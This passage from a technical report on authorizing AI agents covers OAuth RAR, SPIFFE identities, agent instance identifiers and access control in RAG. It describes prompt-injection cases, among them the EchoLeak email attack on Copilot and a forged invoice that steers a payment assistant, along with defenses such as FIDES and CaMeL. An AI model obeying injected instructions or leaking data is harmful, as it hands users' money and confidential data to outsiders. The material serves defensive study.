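| Pay 4,200 euros to that account | Allowed | Refused |
| Pay 420 euros to a thief's account | Allowed | Refused |
| Pay a different supplier | Allowed | Refused |
| Cancel the payment afterwards | Depends on what the label covers | Refused, because `actions` lists only `initiate` |
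| Pay the same 420 euros a second time | Allowed until the token expires | Depends on the definition of the type |

As the last row shows, none of the common fields limits how often a client may use a permission. If the company wants to allow only one payment rather than several, the definition of `payment_initiation` has to include that rule, and the payment service has to keep a record of the payments it has made.

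### From request to enforcement

The authorization server first checks the object. It must refuse a type it doesn't know, a field that the type doesn't define, a value of the wrong kind or an object missing a required field. This strictness is useful with agents because, if a model makes up a plausible field, the server returns an error instead of guessing what was intended.

The server then shows the employee the assistant's request, with any scopes and details combined. Whoever runs the server decides how this looks. A good screen for the Marlow request would show the amount, the name and the account number, so approving it would be much better evidence of intent than clicking "allow access to payments". It would still be weak protection against the forged invoice. If the assistant copied the account number from the forgery, the screen would show the right name and amount but the wrong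 account number, and hardly anyone in accounts knows the correct 22 characters by heart.

The request normally passes through the browser on its way to the server, and a user or malicious software could alter it there. A client can prevent this by signing the request, or by sending it to the server directly and giving the browser only a reference. The second method also keeps account numbers out of web addresses and avoids the very long addresses that long JSON objects produce.

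The employee may approve less than the assistant asked for, and the assistant can later request a token for only part of what the employee approved, such as one that can read the invoice but not pay it. The authorization server must then decide whether the new request falls within what the employee approved, and Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell offer no general method for this. `write` may include `read` in one service but not in another, so each type needs its own comparison rules. Comparing scopes raises the same problem, but there are fewer of them to compare.

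Along with the token, the server must return the details it granted, which can contain more than the request did. In one of the standard's examples, an application asks to read a medical record without knowing its number. The user picks the record on the authorization server's screen, and the server adds the number to the grant. This "enrichment" is probably the most useful part of RAR for an agent. The assistant could request a payment of 420 euros to Marlow Paper and leave out the account number. The authorization server would fill it in from the supplier record, so the number on the forged invoice would never enter the permission. The type has to allow enrichment, and somebody has to connect the authorization server to the supplier database.

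Finally, the payment service enforces the grant. The authorization server must give it the details, either in a signed access token or in response to a query about the token, which OAuth calls introspection. For each request, the service compares the amount, currency and account with those details. Developers have to write the code for this comparison for every type. A payment service that checks only whether the token is genuine would let the 4,200 euros through, no matter how precisely the JSON describes the grant.

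### Agreed types, and support in 2026

The payment example reflects RAR's origins in open banking, where customers let outside companies read their bank accounts or start payments from them. A bank needs consent to a particular amount and payee before it moves the money. Electronic signature services had a similar need, since a person agrees to sign a specific document. Banks in an open banking scheme can agree once on the fields of a payment request, and every company that connects to them writes its software to match.

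An agent that uses a service for the first time has no such agreement. RAR lets an authorization server publish the names of the types it supports but not their contents, which developers have to look up in documentation. Zehavi (2026), of Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes in the Internet-Draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that the authorization server also publish a machine-readable schema of the permitted fields for each type. A resource server that refused a call because the authorization lacked detail would return a specific error, which could include the exact object the client should request. An agent could then learn the format during the task.

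Zehavi's example shows why this is necessary. It uses the same payment type name as RAR, `payment_initiation`, but its fields are `instructed_amount` and `creditor_account`, while those in the standard's example are `instructedAmount` and `creditorAccount`. Servers must refuse unknown fields, so a client built for one format would fail with a server built for the other.

The proposal also changes who writes the permission, because the payment service can return a ready-made object for the assistant to pass on. The employee then approves terms that the payment service derived from the assistant's failed call. If that call contained the thief's account number, the object may contain it too. Deriving the object from the employee's words instead is a separate problem.

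Good figures on how many authorization servers support RAR in 2026 are hard to find. Support is optional, and Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues mention `authorization_details` in 2025 as something clients and servers may use, alongside scopes, to keep tokens narrow. A client has to check each server's published settings to see whether it accepts any types. Each new type also needs a consent screen, comparison rules and enforcement code, so RAR is easiest to justify when a single request is highly valuable, such as a bank transfer. The work may not be justified for permission to read one folder for ten minutes, though an agent makes far more requests of that kind.

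### What the formal analysis proved

OAuth was widely used for several years before anyone analyzed the whole standard against a detailed model of the web. Earlier studies had mostly looked for mistakes in particular websites. Fett and colleagues built a mathematical model with browsers, cookies, redirects, clients and authorization servers, any of which an attacker could take over. The attacker could send any message it could construct from what it had seen, but could not break encryption. They found four attacks while trying to prove OAuth secure in this model.

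The most serious is the mix-up attack, which affects clients that work with more than one authorization server. In one version, the user starts a login at the attacker's server, which redirects the browser to an honest server. The user logs in there, and the browser returns to the client with a code. The client treats the code as coming from the attacker's server and sends it there to exchange it. The attacker can now log in to the client as the user or, if the client has no secret, get an access token. The remedy is for each authorization server to include its name when it sends the browser back. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues now require every client that can use several authorization servers to defend against mix-ups, and most agents fit that description.

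A second attack exploits web redirects. If the authorization server redirects the browser with status code 307 right after the user submits the login form, the browser resends the form's contents, including the password, to the client. A malicious client can thus collect passwords, which OAuth was meant to prevent. Using status code 303 instead avoids the problem.

In the other two attacks, the victim unknowingly works in the attacker's account. One relies on a `state` value that leaks to another website through the browser's Referer header, which reports the address of the page a visitor came from. The fix is to accept each `state` value only once and restrict that header. The other attack tricks clients that identify authorization servers only by their redirect URI. Clients can prevent it by recording which server the user chose. An agent logged in to the attacker's account might file a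 company's invoices in the attacker's document store.

Fett and colleagues confirmed the attacks on real software, including Facebook's developer kit and the website of the *New York Times*, and the OAuth working group accepted the findings. With the fixes in place, they then proved three properties:

- Authorization: an attacker cannot get at a user's resource through an honest client unless the authorization server, the user's browser or a client the user trusted with a password is compromised.
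- Authentication: under the same conditions, an attacker cannot log in to an honest client as the user.
- Session integrity: a client gains access for a user only if that user started the process, and if the authorization server is honest, the access is to the account the user chose.

The first two hold even if the attacker controls the network. The third holds only against attackers who run their own websites, because someone who controls the network can plant cookies and log a user in to the wrong account regardless of OAuth.

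This strong result is a good reason to build on OAuth rather than invent a new protocol for agents. However, it depends on clients and servers encrypting their connections, keeping untrusted scripts off their pages and choosing a fresh `state` for every login. It also predates RAR and DPoP, and researchers have continued to find problems. In December 2025 the working group took up *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), a draft on threats discovered since the earlier advice.

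For agents, the model's more important limits are that it leaves out token expiry, token revocation and scopes. Fett and colleagues omit scopes because their meaning differs from server to server, and assume instead that every client gets full access to the user's data. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a client given narrow permission can't exceed it.

The proof also does not cover what a client does with its access. In the proof, an honest client is one that follows the protocol. The assistant that pays the forged invoice is honest in this sense, because it sends the right code to the right server, keeps its verifier secret and presents a valid token. Session integrity, the property closest to a guarantee about the user's intention, also holds, since the employee did connect the assistant to the payment service. As Surapani and colleagues describe the gap, an agent may hold a valid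 token and still lack the delegated authority for the particular request it makes.

Even a request the user wanted can have consequences that the token doesn't describe. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, imagine an agent permitted to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only computer in a data center. The price, seller and delivery are all correct, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential. A RAR-style payment permission would have set the amount and the payee, but the agent would still have gained administrator access.

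## SPIFFE and workload identity (from 2016)

In the authorization code flow, the assistant has to prove its own identity, usually with a client secret, before it can exchange a code for a token. If a developer writes that secret into the code, everyone who can read the code has it. Storing the secret in a vault, a server that releases secrets to approved programs, is safer. But the assistant then needs another credential to prove its identity to the vault. Engineers call this need for a first credential to fetch the others the "secret zero" problem.

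SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard that dates from 2016, identifies a newly started program using information that the systems around it already have, instead of a secret installed with it. For example, the operating system has a record of the user account the program runs under, and the cloud provider has a record of the machine. A trusted service checks these facts and gives the program a signed document that proves its name. SPIRE, the reference implementation, does the checking and signing.

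### A name for the invoice assistant

A SPIFFE ID is a name in the form of a URI, the format that web addresses also use. The invoice assistant's could be:

```text
spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-assistant
```

The first part, `example.com`, is the trust domain, which is the set of systems that accept identities from the same issuing authority. The rest is a path, and the SPIFFE standard leaves its meaning to the administrator. The word `finance` is therefore evidence of who runs the assistant only if the company has a rule about who gets such names. An administrator can also use a random string as the path and keep the description in a separate registry.

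No central office assigns trust domain names, so two companies could both call theirs `production`. The two domains couldn't connect to each other, but neither would accept the other's identities by mistake, because each signs with its own keys.

A workload proves its SPIFFE ID with an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), which contains the ID and a signature from the trust domain's authority. Two of the three forms of SVID also contain a public key, and the workload keeps the matching private key.

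### How SPIRE issues an identity

SPIRE consists of a server, which signs SVIDs, and a small helper program on every machine. SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", although it has nothing to do with AI. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows the process on a machine in Amazon's cloud. For the invoice assistant, it would go like this:

1. An administrator registers the assistant with the server. As SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* explains, each registration entry contains a SPIFFE ID, one or more selectors and a parent ID. A selector is a fact that must be true of the process, for example that it runs under the Unix user account `invoice`. The parent ID ties the entry to the helpers that may hand out this identity.
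2. The helper starts and goes through node attestation, a check of the machine. It obtains an identity document for the machine from Amazon and sends it to the server, which asks Amazon whether the document is valid. The server then gives the helper an SVID of its own.
3. The server sends the helper the registration entries for its machine, and no others. The helper creates a key pair for the assistant, has the server sign an SVID for it and stores the result.
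4. The assistant starts and asks for its identity through the Workload API, a connection that exists only inside the machine. It presents no password or key. The helper begins workload attestation, a check of the process: it asks the operating system which process is calling and collects facts such as its user account.
5. The helper compares these facts with the selectors in the registration entries. If they match the assistant's entry, it hands over the SVID.
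6. Before the SVID expires, the helper supplies a new one. This rotation needs no administrator, so lifetimes can be short.

The assistant never had a first secret, but the company now has to trust Amazon, the operating system and whoever writes the registration entries. Someone also has to give the helper the server's public keys and make sure they are genuine. If no platform can verify a machine's identity, SPIRE uses a join token, a shared secret that works only once.

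Any process that matches the selectors gets the identity, which is a problem for agents that can run commands. If the assistant runs the model's shell commands under its own user account, a command may match the same selectors and could request the assistant's SVID from the Workload API. Kasselman and colleagues require that credentials be kept away from the model, so the company would have to run such commands under a different account or in a sandbox.

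Two trust domains can also federate, so that each accepts the other's SVIDs. Each domain publishes its bundle, the set of public keys that verify its SVIDs, and regularly fetches the other's. If Marlow Paper had a trust domain, its billing system could deliver invoices to the company's document store under Marlow's SPIFFE ID, and the store could refuse any "Marlow" invoice from another source. That would block a forgery sent by an outsider, but not one sent from inside Marlow's billing system.

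The SPIFFE project advises caution about anything else a foreign SVID contains. An "admin" role in one domain does not apply in another. If a partner's SVID includes a claim that a shared customer has logged in, an intruder who controls the partner's domain could make the same claim about any customer.

### What a thief gains from each kind of SVID

| Form | What a thief can do with a copy | Usual lifetime |
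|---|---|---|
| X.509-SVID, a certificate | Nothing without the private key | Minutes to hours |
| JWT-SVID, a bearer token | Act as the workload toward every service the token names, until it expires | Seconds to a few minutes |
| WIT-SVID, a token tied to a key | Nothing without the private key or a captured proof | Minutes to hours |

The X.509 form works with mutual TLS and authenticates a whole connection, so it shares mutual TLS's problem with proxies that end the connection.

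A JWT-SVID travels inside the request, so it passes through such a proxy. It has to be a bearer token to work with existing JSON Web Token software. A dishonest recipient is therefore as much of a risk as a thief, because it can forward the token to any other service listed as its audience. To limit this risk, SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* specification strongly recommends a single audience per token, similar to the OAuth advice on access tokens.

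The newest form, WIT-SVID (WIT stands for Workload Identity Token), also travels inside the request but contains the workload's public key. With each request, the assistant sends a short proof signed with its private key, much as it would with DPoP. Someone who captures both the token and a proof may be able to reuse them. According to SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* specification, an attacker can send the recipient a wide range of requests if the proof names only that recipient, but can do little more than repeat the same payment if the proof names an action and its parameters. The payment service can prevent even that by accepting each proof only once. These protections work only if the service compares the proof with the request it received.

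For an assistant that makes payments, X.509 or WIT is clearly the better choice. Of the two, X.509 has far wider software support. The SPIFFE project still classes WIT-SVID as "incubating", and the token format it builds on is unfinished. That format comes from WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). According to notes from the July 2026 IETF meeting, the format's editors were still cleaning up the text and hoped to finish before November.

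None of the three forms protects against an intruder who controls the assistant's process, because the intruder can ask the helper for a new SVID whenever the old one expires.

### Tokens from the platform

A company can avoid stored secrets without installing SPIRE if the platform that runs its software already signs tokens. Cloud providers call this workload identity federation. It uses OpenID Connect, which was made for people logging in, to identify a job.

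Suppose the assistant runs on a virtual machine in Google's cloud and the invoices are in Microsoft's. The assistant asks Google for an ID token addressed to Microsoft. Google signs one whose `sub` claim identifies the machine's service account, an account for software rather than a person. The assistant presents the token to Microsoft's authorization server, where an administrator has already recorded which issuer and `sub` value to accept. The server checks Google's signature and returns a short-lived access token.

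The setup is easy to get wrong. According to Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation*, the `sub` value is a long number and not the account's readable email address, so an administrator who enters the email address creates a rule that never matches. The same page notes that any process on the virtual machine can obtain the token. If the assistant shares its machine with a program that formats reports, that program can fetch the same token and read the invoices. SPIRE can tell the two programs apart because it checks the process as well as the machine, a combination that CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* presents as central to the design. (CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, hosts both projects.)

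A company can also combine the two routes. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that an agent exchange its SVID through workload identity federation when an outside service doesn't accept SVIDs. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton, Steele and colleagues (2026) propose a related method for agents. The platform would sign a token that names one workload, and the outside service would need only one setup for the whole platform.

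### An SVID in place of the client secret

The assistant now has an SVID, but most authorization servers still expect a client secret. *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann et al., 2026) defines how a client can present an SVID instead. The IETF's *Call for adoption* (2025) proposed an earlier version to the OAuth working group in November 2025, and the group has since adopted it as an Internet-Draft.

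With the JWT form, the assistant attaches a token like this one to its request for an access token:

```json
{
  "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-assistant",
  "aud": ["https://login.example.com/"],
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796461500
}
```

The two times are five minutes apart, as in the draft's example. The authorization server checks the signature against the trust domain's keys, confirms that the token has not expired and that its only audience is this server, and looks for a registered client with this SPIFFE ID. With the X.509 form, the assistant uses its certificate to open a mutual TLS connection to the server. With the WIT form, it sends the token and a signed proof.

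The server needs a reliable source for the trust domain's keys. An SVID doesn't include the address where its domain publishes them, so an administrator has to enter it by hand. Schwenkschuster and colleagues forbid servers to check X.509-SVIDs against the usual list of public certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates for websites, because any company on the list could issue a certificate for any SPIFFE ID, including the assistant's. They also warn against accepting a token as an SVID just because its signature is valid and its `sub` looks like a SPIFFE ID, since a platform may sign ordinary login tokens with the same keys.

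One registration can cover many workloads. If the company registers `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-assistant/*`, the server accepts `.../invoice-assistant/17` and `.../invoice-assistant/18` as the same client, but not `.../invoice-assistant-test`. This suits agents, because a platform may start and stop hundreds of them.

The draft is unfinished and still contains the editors' to-do notes. It lists one implementation, in the open-source authorization server Keycloak. The draft changes only how the client authenticates, so the employee's approval and the limits in `authorization_details` work as before. The choice of SVID form matters most in the client credentials flow, where no user takes part. In that flow, a thief could get an access token with only a copied JWT-SVID addressed to the authorization server.

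### Google's agent identities

Google Cloud has built SPIFFE into its agent platform. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, each agent receives a SPIFFE ID when a customer deploys it, along with an X.509 certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. An ID looks like this, with the middle shortened:

```text
spiffe://agents.global.org-123456789012.system.id.goog/resources/aiplatform/.../reasoningEngines/my-test-agent
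```

Administrators grant permissions directly to this name. Google binds the agent's access tokens for Google's cloud services to the certificate, so a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. A 24-hour certificate lifetime is long by SPIFFE's standards, but a thief would also need the certificate's private key. Agent Identity covers Google's Agent Runtime, Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run, and Google Cloud's *Agent Identity* page also lists Google Kubernetes Engine.

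For services outside Google, a separate component called the auth manager stores users' OAuth tokens and other credentials. The agent authenticates to the auth manager with its SPIFFE ID. If customers also use Gemini Enterprise and Google's gateway for agents, the auth manager encrypts users' credentials and the gateway decrypts them, so the agent never has a readable copy. When an agent acts for a user, the logs show both identities. This design works well for the first three questions the payment service has to answer: which software is calling, for whom and with what permission.

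However, each name is tied to the hosting resource, not to the agent's behavior. If a customer deletes an agent and deploys a replacement with the same code and settings, the replacement gets a new ID and none of the old permissions. If the customer keeps the resource but changes the model or the instructions, the ID presumably stays the same, even though the agent may act differently. Permissions granted to a deleted agent remain in the policy as inactive entries until somebody removes them.

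### What the name leaves out

An SVID shows that a process matched certain facts about its software and location. In the Marlow payment, the payment service can use it to identify the caller as the invoice assistant. The SVID doesn't show which employee made the request, what the task was, which model chose the action or what text the model had been given.

A company could add some of this to the SVID, since the JWT and WIT forms allow extra fields. The SPIFFE project advises against including facts that may change, such as roles and access policies, because other systems will treat them as true until the SVID expires. The employee and the task change with every request, and the model's context changes with every step of the loop, so none of them belong in an SVID that lasts an hour. The model version changes less often and would be easier to include.

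Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, focus on credentials that don't identify an agent's owner. In one example, a campus network may treat an agent as a guest because its credential identifies only the agent. They propose a "dual-identity credential" that names both the agent and its owner, so the network can see that the agent represents Alice in research and development and give it her department's access. Alice could sign the agent's request, an organization's gateway could sign for many agents, or the identity server could ask the owner before issuing the credential. Ni and Liu acknowledge that a rogue agent might persuade its owner to sign, and that anyone who breaks into the gateway could approve anything.

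The proposal suits an agent that works for one person. The invoice assistant serves everyone in the accounts department, perhaps several people in the same minute, and would need a new credential for each person. An OAuth access token is a better place for the employee's identity because the authorization server already issues one for each grant.

A SPIFFE ID also doesn't distinguish between copies of the assistant. SPIRE gives the same ID to every process that matches the entry, and the WIT-SVID specification lets copies on one machine share the same document and key. If ten copies are running and one pays the thief, the SPIFFE ID in the payment service's log doesn't show which one did. A single process may also handle many conversations at once, and SPIRE can't distinguish between them.

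Sub-agents can be even harder to identify. Suppose the assistant starts a sub-agent to compare the invoice with the delivery note. If the sub-agent is a second loop of model calls inside the same process, it has no SPIFFE ID of its own, and everything it does appears under the assistant's ID. When it runs as a new process, it gets its own ID only if someone has written a registration entry that distinguishes it.

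### Software or instance?

OAuth client identifiers are similarly ambiguous, since one may refer to a piece of software or to a single running copy of it. The difference rarely mattered for most of OAuth's history, but it came up repeatedly in 2026. The June minutes of the IETF OAuth working group record the question "Can we collapse this to WIMSE identities and be done?", followed by a note that an instance identifier is separate from a class identifier. Minutes from the IETF WIMSE group two days later record the argument that agents are workloads and that people tend to invent unnecessary "AI" protocols.

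The two groups took up the question together at IETF 127, the task force's San Francisco meeting in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the joint session discussed how imprecise OAuth had been about software and its instances, but she mentions no decision. She uses the sub-agent as her example and asks what a service needs to know when it deals with one.

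The main argument for finer identities is that they help a company respond to an incident. *Client instances are actors not new clients* describes a hosted agent that steals customer records. The agent's token, the user's delegation, the scope and the DPoP proof are all valid. The company can see that the planning agent acted for Alice, but not which running copy did it or whether that copy had started a compromised sub-agent, so it can't tell whether to shut down one copy or all of them.

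To remedy this, McGuinness (2026) proposes in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* that the agent platform, or another party that can vouch for the agent, give each session or task an instance identifier. The authorization server puts this identifier in the access token next to the existing client identifier. The platform can also state which model it has configured and must issue a new statement when that changes, but the agent may still send individual steps to other models. A sub-agent that needs its own token must present its own evidence, and its token also lists the agent that started it. A compromised agent therefore can't hide by starting sub-agents that get their own tokens, but a sub-agent that reuses its parent's token would still be invisible.

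These identifiers are only as reliable as whoever issues them. McGuinness distinguishes a platform's statements about its own sessions, which amount to internal bookkeeping, from evidence provided by secure hardware or an independent party. A service learns very little from such statements if the platform is compromised.

Flanagan objects that people often ask for identity when they need something else. A service can verify that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted it, and knowing which software is calling helps little in deciding whether to allow the call. She also warns that detailed identifiers could let services link different parts of a person's life, such as a medical condition and a job search.

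Agents need one identifier for the software and another for the running instance, because the two do different jobs. Permissions belong with the software's name, since an administrator can't write rules for a session that lasts four minutes. Investigation and emergency shutdown require the instance's identifier. SPIFFE could supply both where each instance runs as a separate process, with IDs such as `.../invoice-assistant/17` under one OAuth registration. Where many conversations share a process, the platform has to supply an identifier for each conversation itself. If it issues a new one for each task, outside services will find it harder to use these identifiers to track a person across tasks.

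## Company documents in the model's input (from 2023)

OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE help a service decide whether to hand over data, but they don't govern what the recipient does with it afterwards. This limit mattered less when a program fetched one file and showed it to the person who asked for it. From 2023, companies connected language models to their internal documents, and a model can combine passages from several files into one answer.

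Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works in four steps:

1. An indexing program splits each document into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.
2. The program stores the passages and vectors in a vector database, which serves as the index.
3. When an employee asks a question, the system turns the question into a vector too and fetches the passages with the closest vectors.
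4. The system puts these passages and the question into a single model input, and the model writes an answer.

Access control works at step 3, where the database can withhold a passage. At step 4 the passages become one sequence of tokens. A developer can write "human resources only" above one of them, but the label is just more text, and nothing forces the model's output to follow it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defenses, concludes that permission rules can hardly constrain a model once it has the text.

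The index needs protection as well, because anyone who can read it can in effect read the documents. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), researchers showed in 2023 that a vector can be turned back into most of its original text, and early releases of several vector databases had no authentication.

### Four ways to search for a salary document

Suppose the company keeps its salary review in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and only the human resources group may open it. Ines works in human resources and Tom in accounts. Both ask the assistant what the head of sales earns. Ines gets the figure under all four common designs, but Tom's result varies:

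| Design | What happens when Tom asks |
|---|---|
| Filter before the search | The search skips the salary review |
| Filter after the search | The search finds the salary review, and the software discards it |
| Separate index for each group | The accounts index doesn't contain the salary review |
| Service account that can read everything | The salary figure enters the model's input, and the model may reveal it |

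Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a system of the first kind. The indexing program copies each document's permissions into the index as lists of user and group identifiers. Tom's search then includes a filter that matches only documents whose lists contain him or a group he belongs to.

Filtering after the search has two weaknesses. If the assistant's own program discards the passages, it has already received the salary figures, and a log or a bug could expose them. Filtering can also leave too few passages. If the five closest passages all come from the salary review, Tom gets no answer, even though the sixth is a published pay scale he is allowed to read.

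A database can compensate by considering more candidates. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how many it needs using an inflation factor, which is the number of passages in the index divided by the number the user may read. If Tom may read 5,000 of 100,000 passages, the factor is 20, so a search that would normally keep 50 candidates has to keep 1,000.

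Separate indexes avoid this wasted work but store shared documents several times. In one test in *HONEYBEE* (2025), a full set of indexes for each role needed 3.5 times the storage of a single index. A partial split made searches six times faster than filtering and needed only 1.4 times the storage. Filters and separate indexes can both keep the salary review from Tom, so the choice between them depends mostly on search speed and storage.

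The service account is the dangerous design, because only the model's instructions prevent Tom from seeing the salary figure. It is also the easiest to build. Microsoft says that giving an application permission to read every SharePoint site is a common mistake, and recommends that administrators approve each site individually.

Even a perfect filter reproduces any mistakes in the permissions. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes a finance analyst who technically had access to a spreadsheet of bonuses but had never looked for it; an assistant can find such a file in seconds.

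### How group claims go stale

The filter needs the list of groups Tom belongs to. Many login servers include it in the ID token as a claim, often called `groups`, that OpenID Connect doesn't define. The assistant reads the claim and adds the groups to the search condition.

The claim lists the groups a person belonged to when the server signed the token. If Ines moves to the sales department at ten o'clock, a token signed at nine still lists her in human resources. The token's expiry time may not help, because an application can copy the groups into its own session and keep using them all day. Looking up the groups in the company directory for each search would avoid this, but would add a request to each one.

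The index also holds a copy of the document's permission list, which can become outdated. If human resources removes Ines from the list in SharePoint, she may still find the passages until the indexing program next runs. Microsoft suggests running the program whenever a permission changes, although the customer in its example accepted a delay.

Outside AI products have the same problem when they copy a company's files. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* reports that in tests from May 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise applied SharePoint permissions as of the last synchronization when customers used copied indexes. A live query lets SharePoint check the current permission, but it can still leak information. In one test, Claude Enterprise summarized a file from search metadata even though a site restriction excluded the user. Microsoft was comparing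 these products with its own Copilot, so its overall ranking deserves some suspicion. But the delay in updating permissions follows from copying them, and Microsoft's engineers report the same delay in their own system.

### Copies that outlast the permission

Suppose Ines asked for a summary of the salary review before she moved to sales. The summary may remain in her chat history and the assistant's long-term memory even after she loses access to the original document. A cache of earlier answers can be worse, because if it matches questions only by their wording, Tom can ask the same question and receive Ines's answer without any search.

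*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes permissions that outlive the consent behind them and access rights that pass between users through shared memory. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers address authority. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested whether memory systems still return a company rule after the company revokes it and replaces it with one that forbids what the old rule allowed. Graphiti returned the revoked rule by default, while mem0 withheld it unless a setting overrode the default. The tests did not cover document permissions, but a memory system that returns a revoked rule could easily return a summary of a document that is now off limits.

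To prevent this, the system has to record which documents each summary, memory and cached answer came from, and check those documents' permissions again before using it. Microsoft recommends this check for cached items, and recommends deleting or re-encrypting them quickly when somebody loses access.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a company's documents. It spreads the salary review's influence across the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. That influence is harder to delete, and the weights have no permission list. A cautious company can leave the review out of training or limit the model to people who may read every training document. If Ines later loses access to the review, the company has to stop her from using the model or train another one without the review.

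### One assistant in a shared channel

Suppose Ines, still in human resources, and Tom add the assistant to a team chat. If it searches with Ines's permissions, Tom may see answers drawn from documents he isn't allowed to open. If it uses only the permissions they share, Ines can't use it there for work that requires her own. South finds that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions.

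Some designs let the model decide what to share. In the tests in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), one agent receives everyone's messages and chooses what to put in the part of the conversation they all see. Models are poor at this kind of access control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites leakage rates of roughly 40 percent when models summarized meetings with several parties, despite explicit privacy instructions in the prompt. Longer conversations made models worse at withholding information.

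*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) instead gives every user a separate context and memory. This is much safer, but the team loses the common conversation it wanted from a shared assistant.

### EchoLeak: permitted reads, forbidden outcome

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, it retrieved the email along with internal data. Its answer then included an image link that contained some of this data. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

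According to Microsoft, Copilot retrieves only content that the current user may access. The employee was allowed to read both the email and the internal data, so retrieval stayed within that limit, and a filter based on the employee's identity would have approved every passage. The researchers objected to the combination, arguing in a remark quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

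Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before its public disclosure, and reported no evidence that attackers had used it. A defense against the general problem would need to track where the data in an answer came from and who would receive it.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control does this outside the model. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use it in FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. Every piece of data has a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers, and an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result:

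```text
readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

If Ines and Omar may read the salary review, and Ines, Omar and Tom may read the pay scale, only Ines and Omar may read a summary of both. The summary is also untrusted if either source is untrusted. Ordinary code attaches these labels based on what entered the model, so the summary keeps them even if the model translates or rewords the text.

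Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels. It can require every recipient of an email to be on the list of readers, which would stop the assistant from sending Tom the summary. It can also refuse a consequential action, such as a payment, if untrusted data influenced the call. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating links to unapproved websites as public channels. That rule alone would not have blocked EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral, the image link pointed to an approved Microsoft Teams address, which forwarded the request to the outsider's server. To block it, the policy would also have to treat approved services that forward requests as public channels.

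Labels spread, so once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can still have a tool send the contents to someone. If the agent needs information from the text, a second model with no tools reads it. Developers can restrict that model's reply to yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room to insert instructions.

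CaMeL, another 2025 design, makes a stricter separation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model writes a complete program from the user's request before it has read any documents. A second model processes the documents while the program runs, and an execution layer tracks where each value came from. The documents can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but they can't add a step.

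### Security and utility figures

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with hidden malicious instructions. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and none succeeded once the policy checks were on. Without any attack, the agents completed these percentages of the ordinary tasks:

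| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered part of the performance lost to the checks, except on the travel tasks, and it did better with a stronger model. But some tasks fail by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids because the file is untrusted. The Marlow payment would fail for the same reason.

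CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's proposed system, SecureClaw, completed 59.

In *SPA*, a later design, Girrens and Wang (2026) consider an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. SPA stores the labels with the saved data, which closes the memory gap for labeled information. Attacks succeeded in 0.2 percent of cases on a test with several consecutive requests, but turning on the label checks reduced completed tasks from 62.5 to 35.3 percent.

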